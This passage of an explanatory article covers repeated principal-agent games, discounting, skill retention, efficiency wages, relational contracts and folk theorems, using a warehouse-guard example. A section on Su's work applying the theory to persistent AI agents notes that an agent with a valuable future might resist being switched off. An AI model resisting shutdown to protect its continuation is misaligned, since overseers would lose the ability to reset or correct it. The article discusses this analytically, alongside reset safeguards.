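# Discount factors and retention rates in repeated principal-agent games: when patience can replace per-period incentives

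## The one-period problem, discounting and retention

In a principal-agent game, a principal delegates work to an agent but cannot see how hard the agent tries. Examples include shareholders and a manager, an insurer and a policyholder, and a bank regulator and a bank. In a repeated game, the same two parties meet period after period, so what happens in one period can change what the agent earns in the next.

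How far patience can replace per-period incentives depends on two numbers. The discount factor, β, measures how much the agent values next period's payoffs relative to this period's. The retention rate, γ, is the fraction of a skill, qualification or reputation that remains one period later. Both need a baseline for comparison, which is what the principal must pay for effort when there is no next period.

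### Buying effort once

Economists use the term moral hazard for the problem that an agent whose effort is unseen may choose too little of it. The term is older than the theory. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) repeats the story that nineteenth-century fire insurers coined it to distinguish careless policyholders from physical hazards such as lightning. Because no court could establish how hard the agent worked, a contract cannot pay for effort itself, only for results that effort makes more likely.

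A warehouse owner hires a guard to walk the rounds at night, which costs the guard c = 1, in the same units as pay. In the morning the owner inspects part of the door log and detects a skipped round with probability q = 0.5. There are no false alarms. Pay cannot be negative, and the guard's outside option, the best alternative to this job, is worth 0. The detection rule comes from Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, where the firm dismisses workers it catches shirking. For now the job lasts only one night, so the owner cannot use dismissal as a threat.

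If the owner could see the guard, the contract could simply pay 1 for each night with rounds and nothing otherwise. This is the first best, the outcome the parties would reach if effort were visible and a contract could specify it.

With effort hidden, a flat wage buys nothing, since the guard can pocket it and sleep. So the owner offers a bonus b and withholds it only if the inspection exposes a skipped round. A guard who walks gets b − c for certain. A guard who sleeps saves the effort and still collects the bonus with probability 1 − q. Walking is at least as good when

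b − c ≥ (1 − q)b, which means b ≥ c/q = 2.

The owner has to pay 2 for work that costs the guard 1, because with any smaller bonus the guard would do better by sleeping. The difference, c/q − c = c(1 − q)/q = 1, is the guard's rent, which is what the agent receives above effort cost and outside option. The rent shrinks as inspection improves. If inspection exposed only a quarter of skipped rounds, the bonus would have to be 4 and the rent would be 3, while perfect inspection would reduce the rent to zero.

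The rule that pay cannot go below zero matters a great deal here. Without it, the owner could pay 1 on an ordinary night and charge a fine of 1 after an exposed one. A guard who walks the rounds would net 0, and a guard who sleeps would also average 0, gaining 1 half the time and losing 1 the other half. The owner would get the rounds for 1, as in the first best. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, prove the general result that the principal loses nothing by being unable to observe effort if the agent is risk-neutral and the principal can levy fines. A risk-neutral agent cares only about average pay. Selling the agent the whole business for an upfront price works equally well, because the agent then keeps every extra unit of profit.

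Both remedies need an agent with money to lose. Limited liability is the rule that pay cannot fall below a floor. Duetting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) define it in the strict form used in the guard example, where payments run only from principal to agent. A lower floor reduces the rent. If the guard could lose up to 0.5, the owner would set the fine at 0.5 and the bonus at 1.5, and the rent would halve. The rent would vanish only if the guard could lose 1.

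The rent transfers money from owner to guard, but it can also prevent worthwhile work. Suppose the rounds are worth 1.5 to the owner and cost the guard 1 in effort. Both could gain from them, but the owner will not pay the 2 needed to induce them, so the warehouse goes unguarded. When effort can vary by degree, the principal induces too little of it. In an example from Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, the agent chooses the probability e of a success worth x, at a cost of ve²/2. If effort is visible, the best choice is e = x/v. If it is hidden, a success bonus w induces e = w/v, and the principal's profit, (x − w)w/v, is highest at w = x/2. Effort is then half the first-best level, and the agent still receives a rent of x²/(8v).

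### The cost of risk

A guard who works knows exactly what the pay will be, because inspections never wrongly find shirking. In most jobs, effort is harder to measure accurately. A salesperson can work hard all month and sell nothing, so pay based on sales exposes them to luck. If the agent is risk-averse, preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, someone has to bear the cost of that risk.

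In an example using a utility function from the family that Laffont and Martimort work with, pay of x gives a seller satisfaction √(1 + 2x) − 1, and effort reduces satisfaction by 1 unit. A seller who works makes a sale half the time, and one who does not work never makes a sale. If the principal could see effort, flat pay of 1.5 would be just enough to get the seller to work. When effort is hidden, the principal pays nothing without a sale, so the pay for a sale must be worth 2 units of satisfaction, which takes 4 units of money. Average pay is then 2. The extra 0.5 compensates the seller for risk. It is not a rent, because the seller ends up no better off than with the outside option, so the extra money benefits neither party.

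In general, this extra cost is a·c²·p(1 − p)/(2d²), where a measures risk aversion, p is the chance of success for an agent who works, and d is the amount by which effort raises that chance. For the guard, p = 1, so the extra cost is zero. When p is below 1, the cost rises quickly as d shrinks, that is, as effort affects the result less.

Principals can respond by making pay less sensitive to results. In the standard linear model, where the agent gets a fixed sum plus a share of output, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo derive the best share as 1/(1 + avσ²), where a is the agent's risk aversion, v is how steeply effort costs rise, and σ² is the variance of output. A risk-neutral agent would keep all of any extra output, but when avσ² = 1 the share falls to a half, and effort falls with it. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, explains why no one-period contract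 can both share risk efficiently and motivate effort. A risk-neutral principal and a risk-averse agent share risk efficiently only if pay is the same after success and failure, and an agent paid the same either way makes no effort.

It is less clear how much this cost matters in actual workplaces. If it were large, pay should depend less on results in riskier jobs, but Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, finds the evidence for that pattern weak at best. One explanation, from the economist Canice Prendergast, is that firms in uncertain surroundings let employees choose their tasks and then need performance pay to steer them, while in calmer surroundings a manager assigns the tasks and pays a fixed wage. The rent is therefore the safer of the two costs to focus on, though the problem of risk shaped much of the theory of repeated games.

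### What the future is worth

The discount factor β is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit of reward next period. A unit two periods away is worth β², and a unit every period for ever, starting now, is worth

1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β).

At β = 0.5 that sum is 2, at 0.8 it is 5, and at 0.95 it is 20. The sum grows steeply as β approaches 1, which is why so many results in this literature cover only agents who are "sufficiently patient". Theorists often multiply such totals by 1 − β to get an average per period, so they can compare a long relationship with a single round of play.

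A discount factor depends on the length of the period. Someone who values next month at 0.99 of this month values next year at about 0.89 of this year. The same agent therefore has a different β under monthly pay than under yearly pay, and can look much less patient under annual reviews than under weekly ones.

β reflects both pure patience and the continuation probability, which is the chance that the relationship lasts another period. For a risk-neutral agent, β is the product of the two. If the guard values next period at 0.95 of this one, but the warehouse closes with probability 0.1 each period, then β = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A unit of pay per period for ever is then worth about 6.9 to the guard, nearly two thirds less than the 20 it would be worth without the risk of closure.

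In theory, the two components of the discount factor are interchangeable, but people in the laboratory treat them a little differently. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They held the overall discount factor at 0.75 and varied whether it came from shrinking payoffs or random endings. Cooperation was highest when it came from random endings alone. When they combined shrinking payoffs with a longer expected game, more subjects defected throughout. Multiplying the two components into a single β is standard practice and a fair approximation, but a β estimated from one source may not carry over exactly to the other.

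### What lasts until next period

Discounting concerns the value of rewards, while retention concerns how much of a stock built by effort, such as a skill, lasts over time. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model people who face a ladder of automated tests, like those lenders and employers use, and who can either become better qualified or only appear so. An agent starts each period with a fraction γ of the true qualification they had after the previous period's effort.

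Let γ = 0.8, so that a skill loses a fifth of its value each period. If a guard has learned the building to a level of 10 and stops studying, the skill falls to 8, 6.4 and 5.12 over the next three periods. The guard must learn 2 units every period to stay at 10. A guard who starts with no skill and learns 1 unit every period approaches a limit of 1/(1 − γ) = 5.

This is the same arithmetic as the present value of a steady income, so β and γ are easy to confuse, especially since Huang and colleagues set both to 0.8 in their main simulations. One measures the agent's patience, and the other measures how much of a skill the agent retains. A patient agent can have a skill that goes stale fast, as with a tax adviser whose rules change every year, and an impatient agent can have one that hardly fades.

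Retention in this sense is also separate from the chance of keeping the job. Personnel managers use "retention rate" for the share of staff who stay, which belongs with the continuation probability, inside β. A guard may forget the building despite having a secure post, or remember it well despite having a short contract. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the risk of losing a job for reasons unrelated to shirking acts like impatience, so their condition for honest work adds that risk to the discount rate.

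### The letters in the literature

Authors use the same Greek letters for different things. Radner's γ, for example, is the principal's discount factor, not a measure of skill. Continuous-time models, such as the one in Sannikov's *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (2008), use a discount rate r instead of a factor. A higher rate means less patience. Over one period, β = 1/(1 + r) if interest compounds once, or e^(−r) if it compounds continuously.

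| Work | Agent's discounting (β) | Skill retention (γ) | Letters that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | β | γ | α is the principal's discount factor; δ is the boost to qualification at higher levels |
| Radner | δ | none | γ is the principal's discount factor |
| Shapiro and Stiglitz | r, a rate | none | b is the rate at which jobs end for outside reasons |
| Sannikov | r, a rate that principal and agent share | none | γ(a) is how strongly the agent's future value must respond to output to elicit effort a |
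| Fréchette and Yuksel | δ | none | δ is a continuation probability in some treatments and a payoff discount in others |

### When the future can replace the bonus

Now let the guard and the owner meet every period. Write V⁺ for the guard's continuation value after a clean inspection, meaning the discounted total the guard expects from next period onward, and V⁻ for the continuation value after an exposed one. A guard who walks gets b − c + βV⁺. A guard who sleeps gets b + βV⁺ with probability 1 − q and βV⁻ with probability q. Walking is at least as good when

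b ≥ c/q − β(V⁺ − V⁻).

Any flat wage cancels from both sides, so the condition concerns only the per-period incentive, the pay that must depend on this period's result. Each unit of discounted difference between a good future and a bad one reduces the required bonus by one unit. In the example, no bonus is needed once β(V⁺ − V⁻) reaches 2. This requires a gap V⁺ − V⁻ of 2.5 at β = 0.8, 4 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.2.

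An impatient agent therefore needs a very large gap between V⁺ and V⁻, and the principal may have no way to create one. The guard can always leave for an outside option worth 0, so V⁻ cannot fall below 0 and the gap can be large only if V⁺ is large. The owner could raise V⁺ by paying later what the bonus would have paid now. Other employers could also raise it. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) studies managers who have no bonus in their contract but whose performance today raises the wage the market offers them tomorrow. Part of the value could also come from a skill the guard gains through this period's effort.

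The first question is which values of β and γ let future reward reduce or remove the necessary bonus. The second is whether the principal then spends less in total or only spends later, since a smaller bonus does not guarantee lower total spending. Sannikov's model gives the favourable extreme, where incentives become costless as the agent's discount rate approaches zero. Real agents have discount rates well above zero, and the guard's owner has to decide how to pay one of them.

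## Losing the relationship as a substitute for a bonus

The simplest way for the owner to make V⁺ exceed V⁻ is to end the relationship after a bad result. Suppose the owner drops the bonus, pays a flat wage w every night, and dismisses the guard on any morning when an inspection finds a skipped round. A dismissed guard gets only the outside option, worth 0. The guard never pays a fine, so limited liability does not rule out this arrangement.

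### The rent that makes a job worth keeping

Let V be the value of the job to a guard who always walks the rounds. The guard nets w − c each night, so V = (w − c)/(1 − β). Sleeping through one night saves c, but with probability q it costs the guard every later night of the job, which is worth βV today. Walking is at least as good when

qβV ≥ c, which means V ≥ c/(βq).

A guard who cannot gain by sleeping once cannot gain by sleeping every night either, so this comparison is enough. The rent per night, R = w − c, equals (1 − β)V, and the smallest rent that keeps the guard walking is

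R = c(1 − β)/(βq).

With c = 1 and q = 0.5, that is 2 at β = 0.5, 0.22 at β = 0.9 and 0.02 at β = 0.99.

The one-period bonus left the guard a rent of 1, so dismissal is cheaper than the bonus only when β is above 1/(2 − q), which is 2/3 here. The guard receives tonight's wage whether or not they walked, so they risk losing only later wages. A less patient guard gives those wages less weight and therefore needs a higher flat wage.

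The comparison also depends on the quality of inspection, and dismissal helps most when inspections miss the most skipped rounds. If inspections exposed nine skipped rounds in ten, the threshold would rise to 0.91, since the bonus alone would then leave the guard hardly any rent. If they exposed one in ten, the threshold would fall to 0.53. The bonus would then leave a rent of 9 a night, against 1.11 for a flat wage with dismissal at β = 0.9.

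The same condition gives the critical discount factor, the lowest β at which a given rent is enough to elicit effort:

β ≥ c/(c + qR).

A rent of 1 is enough for a guard with β of at least 0.67, a rent of 0.5 is enough if β is at least 0.8, and a rent of 0.1 is enough only if β is at least 0.95. The guard also needs a higher rent if the business might close. At β = 0.95 the guard needs a rent of 0.11, but a one-in-ten risk of closure each period lowers β to 0.855 and raises that rent to 0.34.

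### Why one future can guard every night

A flat wage wastes tonight's pay as an incentive. The owner can do better by holding back the night's pay until after the inspection, and then both withholding it and dismissing the guard if a round was skipped. The guard now stands to lose tonight's pay b as well as the future, so walking is at least as good when

q(b + βV) ≥ c.

Because b = c + (1 − β)V, the amount at stake, b + βV, is c + V. The condition becomes V ≥ c/q − c = c(1 − q)/q, and the rent per night is (1 − β)c(1 − q)/q.

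| β | Bonus every night, no dismissal | Flat wage and dismissal | Withheld pay and dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

*The guard's rent per night, with c = 1 and q = 0.5.*

If the owner uses both withheld pay and dismissal as incentives, the job must be worth c(1 − q)/q = 1 to the guard, whatever β is. This equals the rent in the one-night contract, but the owner pays it only once for the whole relationship. An owner who relied on the nightly bonus alone would pay it every night, for a discounted total of 10 at β = 0.9.

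The saving arises because, as long as the guard keeps working, the same threat of losing the future relationship can deter sleeping every night.

This works even if both sides know which night is the last, provided the owner can be trusted to pay. On that night the owner has to pay the full bonus of 2, which leaves the guard a rent of 1. One night earlier, that future rent is worth β to the guard, so a bonus of 2 − β is enough and that night's rent is 1 − β. The job is then worth (1 − β) + β = 1 from that night on, and the same holds for every earlier night.

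*Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) reaches the same result for a whole career. The worker gains v per unit of time by shirking, and the firm catches shirkers at rate p. With no discounting, the cheapest contract that prevents all shirking pays the worker's outside earnings plus a single premium of v/p at retirement. The guard's premium, c/q − c, approaches v/p as the nights become very short, because one night's effort becomes negligible. Akerlof and Katz treat the premium as a fixed cost of employing someone, which the firm spreads over as long a career as it can.

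### What a dismissed worker goes to

So far, a dismissed guard's outside option has been worth 0. But in a town full of warehouses, the guard might be able to start the same job next door the next night at the same wage. V⁻ would then equal V⁺, and no wage would deter sleeping.

Shapiro and Stiglitz use the threat of dismissal to explain unemployment. When one firm raises its wage above the going rate, its workers have more to lose if they are dismissed. When every firm does so, that advantage disappears, but labour becomes more expensive and firms hire fewer people. Dismissal then hurts because a dismissed worker has to wait for another job. Economists call a wage above the market-clearing level, paid to elicit effort, an efficiency wage.

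Their condition for a whole labour market without unemployment benefits is

w ≥ c + (c/q)(r + j + a),

where r is the discount rate, j is the rate at which jobs end for outside reasons and a is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs. For an isolated guard with a secure post, j and a are zero. The rent is then rc/q, which matches the earlier formula because r = (1 − β)/β.

The rehiring rate a enters the condition in the same way as the discount rate r, and it can easily be much larger. For example, let c = 1, q = 0.5, r = 0.01 and j = 0.02, with rates measured per month. If 5% of workers are unemployed and flows into and out of jobs balance, a is 0.38, which implies an average wait of about two and a half months for a new job. The required premium over effort cost is then 0.82, of which only 0.02 is due to the discount rate. If unemployment is 10%, the average wait is over five months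 and the premium falls to 0.42. A patient worker in a tight labour market can therefore be much more expensive to motivate than an impatient worker with poor job prospects.

As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit, so Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that full employment is impossible when monitoring is imperfect. Unemployed workers would accept less than the going wage, but at a lower wage their promise to work hard would not be credible. Unemployment benefits raise the wage firms must pay because they make dismissal less painful. When dismissed workers face large search or moving costs, or lose much of the value of skills that only their old employer rewards, less unemployment is needed to keep people working hard.

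Shapiro and Stiglitz also explain why their firms dismiss shirkers instead of cutting their wages. A worker on a reduced wage has less to lose and would shirk again.

### Bonds and deferred pay

The rent still costs the owner money. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed a way to recover it from officials who might take bribes. A government can pay these officials enough to make dismissal costly and charge them an entrance fee for the post.

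In the warehouse example with β = 0.9, where the owner can withhold pay and dismiss the guard, the guard would buy the job for 1 and then earn a rent of 0.1 a night, which is in effect interest on that payment. The rent has a present value of 1, so the guard breaks even and the owner gets the rounds at cost, as in the first best.

Akerlof and Katz note that firms rarely ask for such payments. One reason is that many workers do not have the money, which also ruled out fines in the one-night contract. Shapiro and Stiglitz consider another problem more fundamental. An employer who holds a deposit gains by accusing an honest worker of shirking and keeping the money, and outsiders can seldom tell who is right.

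A worker can also build up a deposit gradually, by accepting less than the job is worth in the early years and more in the later ones. The labour economist Edward Lazear made this argument in 1979. Because of the incentives this creates, a firm and its workers may prefer pay that rises steeply with age, even if older workers are no more productive.

Rising pay does not fully replace an entrance fee, because a new recruit has not yet deferred any pay. Suppose a worker could earn 1,000 a month elsewhere, values shirking at 500 a month, and faces detection at a rate of 0.1 a month. The worker will then shirk unless at least v/p = 5,000 is at stake. If the firm pays only the market total and holds all of it until the end of a ten-year career, the worker takes five months to build up that stake and shirks until then. In Akerlof and Katz's model, the firm prefers to add a premium of 5,000 and have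 no shirking at all.

The premium's advantage is small in this example. With no premium, the firm pays 120,000 for 115 months of work, about 1,043 a month. With the premium, it pays 125,000 for 120 months, about 1,042 a month. The result also depends on shirkers producing nothing. If they produce something and careers are long, Akerlof and Katz find that the firm does better by tolerating some early shirking and paying no premium. The same is true if productivity rises quickly with age, unless it rises only for people who work. The predicted rent for an honest firm is therefore less certain for long careers than for the guard's job.

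Akerlof and Katz assume that firms never dismiss a worker without cause. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that firms are strongly tempted to do so when pay rises over time, since they gain most by dismissing workers just before the high-wage years begin. A reputation for honesty restrains firms only partly, because job applicants often do not know a firm's record and cannot tell fair dismissals from unfair ones.

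### The principal's promise

If the owner can withhold pay for bad work and no court can check the inspection log, on any night the owner can find fault with good work and keep the money. A flat wage with the threat of dismissal avoids this problem, because a court can enforce the wage and the owner can dismiss the worker without anyone's permission. A discretionary bonus is a promise that the owner will keep only if the relationship is worth more than the money saved by breaking it.

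Economists call an agreement of this kind, which no court enforces and which holds because both sides value the future, a relational contract. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, look back at a result they published in 1989. A buyer and a supplier can both see how well the supplier performed, but neither can prove it in court. They share the discount factor β. If every period is alike, the buyer and supplier can sustain performance that costs c and is worth v when

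β/(1 − β) × (v − c − o) ≥ c,

where o is what the two could earn in total by not trading with each other. The expression in brackets is their joint gain per period, and the left-hand side is the discounted total of that gain from the next period onward.

Only the sum of the two gains matters, not how the parties divide it, and payments between them cancel out of that sum. If the supplier receives the gain, the fear of losing it deters poor work directly. If the buyer receives it, the fear of losing it makes the buyer pay the promised bonus, which motivates the supplier.

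The condition simplifies to c ≤ β(v − o), so trust can support a task only if its cost is at most β times its value above the alternatives. If each round costs 1 and is worth 1.5 more than the alternatives, β must be at least 2/3. MacLeod and Malcomson write that β may be too low because of high interest rates, weak contract enforcement or the risk that a government seizes assets, so an economy with poor courts may also have weak informal agreements.

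Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, extends this to an agent whose effort is hidden. The bonus then has to depend on an imperfect signal of effort, such as the door log, and the limit falls on how much pay can vary with that signal. The owner will pay a bonus no larger than the owner's discounted future gain from the relationship. The guard, if contracts allow fines, will pay one no larger than the guard's own discounted future gain. Adding the two, the spread between the highest and lowest pay for a period can be at most

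β/(1 − β) × S,

where S is the joint surplus per period, what the relationship yields above both parties' outside options.

In the warehouse, S is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the required spread is c/q = 2, so β/(1 − β) must be at least 4, or β ≥ 0.8. This is higher than the 2/3 needed when both sides can see performance, because a less informative signal requires a larger spread. In general, the critical discount factor is c/(c + qS), which is the flat-wage expression with the whole surplus in place of the rent. If inspection exposed only one skipped round in ten, the critical discount factor would be 0.95.

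The two arrangements that need no money from the guard both fail when β is below 0.8. At β = 0.8, a flat wage with dismissal requires a rent of 0.5, which is the entire surplus, so the owner keeps nothing. With withheld pay and dismissal, the owner pays 1.2 a night, the guard's rent is 0.2 and the owner keeps 0.3. The discounted value of the owner's 0.3 a night from tomorrow onward is 1.2, just enough to make paying tonight's 1.2 worthwhile.

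When β is above 0.8, the form of pay determines how the owner and guard split the surplus. At β = 0.9, the owner keeps 0.28 a night under a flat wage and 0.4 with withheld pay, and would keep the whole 0.5 if the guard could also pay the entrance fee.

Levin also shows that the best contract can be stationary, with the same terms in every period. A principal could reward good work by promising better terms later. But if both parties are risk-neutral and discount future money equally, the principal can instead pay the value of that promise immediately and keep the same terms, so nobody needs to keep track of past results.

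The best contract for hidden effort also has just two levels of pay, one for outcomes that point strongly enough to effort and one for the rest. Since the total spread in pay is limited, it is best to use all of it on that one distinction. Both findings depend on risk neutrality. A risk-averse agent would prefer to bear a loss over many periods, and an agent without money may be unable to settle up at once.

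MacLeod and Malcomson also consider whether the parties would carry out their threats to end the relationship. Ending a profitable relationship hurts both parties, so after one of them breaks the agreement, they have good reason to forgive and start again. If both expect forgiveness, the threat doesn't deter either of them from breaking the agreement.

After a breach, the parties can continue the relationship efficiently but give all the future gains to the injured party, a solution MacLeod and Malcomson credit to Eric van Damme and to Levin. The offender loses as much as under a break-up, and the injured party has no reason to agree to milder terms. Each party must be able to pay the other freely, so this remedy suits two firms better than an employer and a guard with no savings.

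The warehouse owner can credibly threaten to dismiss a guard who is easy to replace, because the owner loses nothing by carrying out the threat. But the owner also loses nothing by breaking a promise to pay that guard a bonus, unless the next guard hears about it. The promise is credible only if the owner has a reputation to protect among guards or the guard is hard to replace.

The same trade-off appears across a whole market. The economist Lorne Carmichael objected in 1985 that efficiency wages do not by themselves explain unemployment, since firms could use bonds or bonuses that leave workers no better off than they would be elsewhere. MacLeod and Malcomson's result allows either workers or firms to receive the gains from continuing the relationship. If workers receive them, the market has unemployed people who would like their jobs. If firms receive them, the market has vacancies that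 firms cannot fill, and a firm that breaks its word has trouble finding a replacement worker. Theory alone does not determine which of these a market will have.

### When the agent cannot tell how committed the principal is

To judge whether a promised bonus is credible, the guard must know how much the owner values the relationship. At β = 0.9, an owner who gains 0.4 a night from keeping the guard will honour a bonus of up to 3.6. An owner who has found a buyer for the building, and gains only 0.05 a night from staying in business, will honour no more than 0.45. If each promises a guard a bonus of 1.1 a night, payable in the morning, only the first owner will pay it.

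Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies a principal who privately knows how good their alternative to the relationship is. The result depends on who sets the terms. If the principal does, a principal with a good alternative wants to appear committed in order to promise a large bonus, benefit from the agent's effort and then default. A committed principal cannot distinguish themselves by offering a more generous contract, because a principal with a good alternative would gain even more by offering the same one.

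The best contract then takes one of two forms. In one, both types of principal offer the weak incentives that even the less committed type would honour. In the other, both offer strong incentives until the less committed type defaults. The principal must compensate the agent for the risk of default, so strong incentives are worth offering only if the agent is already fairly confident in the principal. If guards expect one owner in five to default, a promised 1.1 is worth only 0.88 to them, and the owner would have to promise nearly 1.4 for it to be worth 1.1.

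In this model, each bonus paid raises the agent's confidence, and over time the principal can offer stronger incentives and get more effort. A long relationship becomes more productive even though neither party becomes more patient.

If the agent sets the terms, a committed principal prefers to seem less committed, since an agent who knew the true value of the relationship would demand more of it. Patience makes this problem worse, because a patient principal will turn down good offers today to get better terms later. The agent therefore learns the principal's type only when both sides discount the future heavily.

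Halac cites several firms that broke informal promises, including Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses, and IBM, which gave up its no-layoff policy in the 1990s. Eastman Kodak instead introduced a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay when takeover rumours unsettled its staff. The cases fit the model but do not test it, since a firm may also cut bonuses because its circumstances have changed.

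### A persistence threshold for AI agents

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the worker has a life outside the firm, and the firm does not set how patient the worker is. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, applies the same theory to personal AI agents that keep an account, a memory and a record of past work. The principal can reset or replace these agents at any time, and so controls whether they have a future.

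The agent chooses high or low effort, which succeeds with probability p_H or p_L and costs c_H or c_L. The principal checks each result with probability s and pays a bonus w for each verified success. After a verified failure the bonus disappears for ever. High effort therefore earns the agent u_H = wsp_H − c_H per period while the arrangement lasts, and low effort earns u_L = wsp_L − c_L. By Su's "persistence threshold" theorem, high effort is rational if and only if

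β ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L,

or at any β if u_H is already at least as large as u_L. Take s = 0.5, p_H = 0.9, p_L = 0.5, c_H = 1, c_L = 0 and w = 4. Then u_H = 0.8, u_L = 1 and the threshold is 0.2. Better checking or a larger bonus lowers it, so a principal who cannot check results well can compensate with a longer relationship.

Su adds to the older theory the idea that β is a property of the surrounding software rather than of the model itself. Retaining the agent's memory, recording its tenure and keeping its accounts open all raise β, and a reset reduces it to zero. Su uses β more broadly than economists usually do. Resets lower the continuation probability, a standard part of β. In Su's account, memory matters to β because it ties future allocations to past conduct, while γ measures how well a stored skill keeps its value.

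Su draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. According to Su, no bonus of any size can keep a stateless agent working hard if the principal's checks are imperfect or the work is costly. But Su's single-period condition is that ws(p_H − p_L) is at least c_H − c_L, and a large enough bonus satisfies it whenever s and p_H − p_L are positive. In the example, a bonus of 5 is enough without any future periods, just as a bonus of 2 was enough for a guard hired for one night.

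Su's reason, that the bonus arrives only after the work, does not change this, because the model counts the bonus within the same period. The claim would hold if the principal reset the agent before paying the bonus, or if the bonus were capped. Su does assume a cap in a later theorem, where the bonus cannot exceed the value of the task. With that cap, the principal in the example could not motivate a stateless agent to do a task worth less than 5.

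The threshold is also too low. Su's proof assumes that low effort always ends the arrangement and high effort always preserves it, but neither follows from the model. In the example, an agent that exerts high effort still fails one time in ten, and the principal checks half of those failures, so the agent loses the bonus with probability 0.05 each period. With low effort, that probability is 0.25, not 1.

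Low effort therefore gains the agent 0.2 now and adds 0.2 to the chance of losing the relationship, so the discounted value of continuing it, βV, must be at least 1. Since V = 0.8/(1 − 0.95β), this requires β ≥ 0.57, nearly three times Su's figure. Persistence can replace monitoring, but it takes much more persistence than the theorem implies.

Su simulated streams of 3,000 tasks for an agent with routing, verification, graded permissions and tenure, then removed one component at a time. Removing tenure changed the return on resources from 16.67 to 16.66. According to Su, the bonus already satisfied the one-period condition, so the prospect of future work could add nothing. The simulation does not settle whether losing the relationship can replace a bonus, because Su did not run the case in which the bonus falls short, the only one in which the threshold matters. Su names that case as the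 most important follow-up experiment.

Su also tested two language models on 60 tasks. Some prompts warned the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the model and budget held fixed, verified success was 87% with the warning and 90% without it, a difference well within chance. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the models always solved them, and the warning had no real consequences for the models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to an actual threat of replacement.

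Su also acknowledges that an agent with a valuable future has a reason to protect it, and that a capable one might resist being switched off, a problem the warehouse owner does not face in the same form. Su's safeguards include a reset that the principal can carry out at any time without negotiating. However, each reset for reasons other than poor performance lowers β and raises the bonus the principal has to pay, as does the risk that the warehouse will close.

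## Noisy results, review periods and the folk theorem

The warehouse owner never has to dismiss a guard who walks every round, because the inspections raise no false alarms. Most work gives noisier results, so a principal who punishes bad results will sometimes punish honest effort. How far patience can replace per-period incentives then depends on how well the results separate shirking from bad luck.

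### Games without noise

Game theorists call the central results about patience in repeated games folk theorems because the idea was widely known before anyone published a proof. According to these theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than a guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the most a player can secure when everyone else acts to keep their payoff as low as possible. The guard can always leave, so the guard's minimum is the outside option of 0.

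James Friedman proved an early version of the folk theorem using a simple threat. The players keep to an agreed plan until someone breaks it, and from then on they play as they would in a single round. This threat sustains only plans that everyone prefers to the one-round outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use harsher punishments, which can sustain more plans.

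Harsh punishments may hurt the punisher more than the offender, so the punisher also needs a reason to carry them out. One option is a longer punishment for anyone who refuses to punish, a still longer one for anyone who refuses to carry out that one, and so on. This fails under discounting, because players care so little about distant periods that extra length soon adds almost nothing. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin instead have both sides hold each other to the minimum for a fixed number of periods after any breach and then return to the plan. A player who refuses to take part restarts the count, so taking part ends the punishment soonest.

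With three or more players, the group must be able to reward those who punish without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this is impossible because the three players always receive identical payoffs. Each has a minimum guarantee of 0, but no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

The theorem allows many outcomes. If the warehouse owner could see the rounds, which create a surplus of 0.5 a night, the theorem would allow the guard any rent between 0 and 0.5, as well as equilibria in which the guard skips half the rounds. It also doesn't give a figure for "sufficiently patient", because the threshold depends on the game. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, the players can only defect when β is below 1/2, and permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly 1/2.

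*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the theorems assume everyone knows the exact discount factor. It studies equilibria that remain optimal at every sufficiently high β. Without noise, a folk theorem still holds, though with a stricter minimum guarantee. With noise, a version holds for principal-agent games if the parties can also base their play on a public random draw, such as a coin toss.

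### Adding noise

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extend the theorem to players who see only a public result that depends partly on luck. Their central condition is that there are plans under which no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of results as a deviation by another, so the results can show which player deviated. The theorem covers principal-agent games, where this condition is easy to meet if the principal's payments are public, because a missed payment can't then be confused with low effort by the agent.

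Like the version without noise, this theorem does not specify how much patience is required. It takes the informativeness of the results as given and lets β approach 1. The theorem can therefore hold even when results contain almost no information about effort, but the β required may then be closer to 1 than any real agent's.

### The cost of punishing bad luck

Suppose a salesperson makes a sale with probability 0.8 in a week when they work and 0.5 in a week when they don't. Working costs them 1, they care only about average pay, pay cannot go below zero, and their outside option is worth 0. In a job that lasts one week, the principal must offer a bonus of 1/0.3 = 3.33 for a sale to make working worthwhile. Average pay is then 2.67 and the rent is 1.67.

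Now the principal replaces the bonus with a flat wage and dismisses the salesperson after any week without a sale. Working raises the chance of keeping the job by 0.3, so the job's value V must satisfy 0.3βV ≥ 1. A salesperson who always works earns the rent R each week and keeps the job with probability 0.8, so V = R/(1 − 0.8β). The smallest rent that elicits work is

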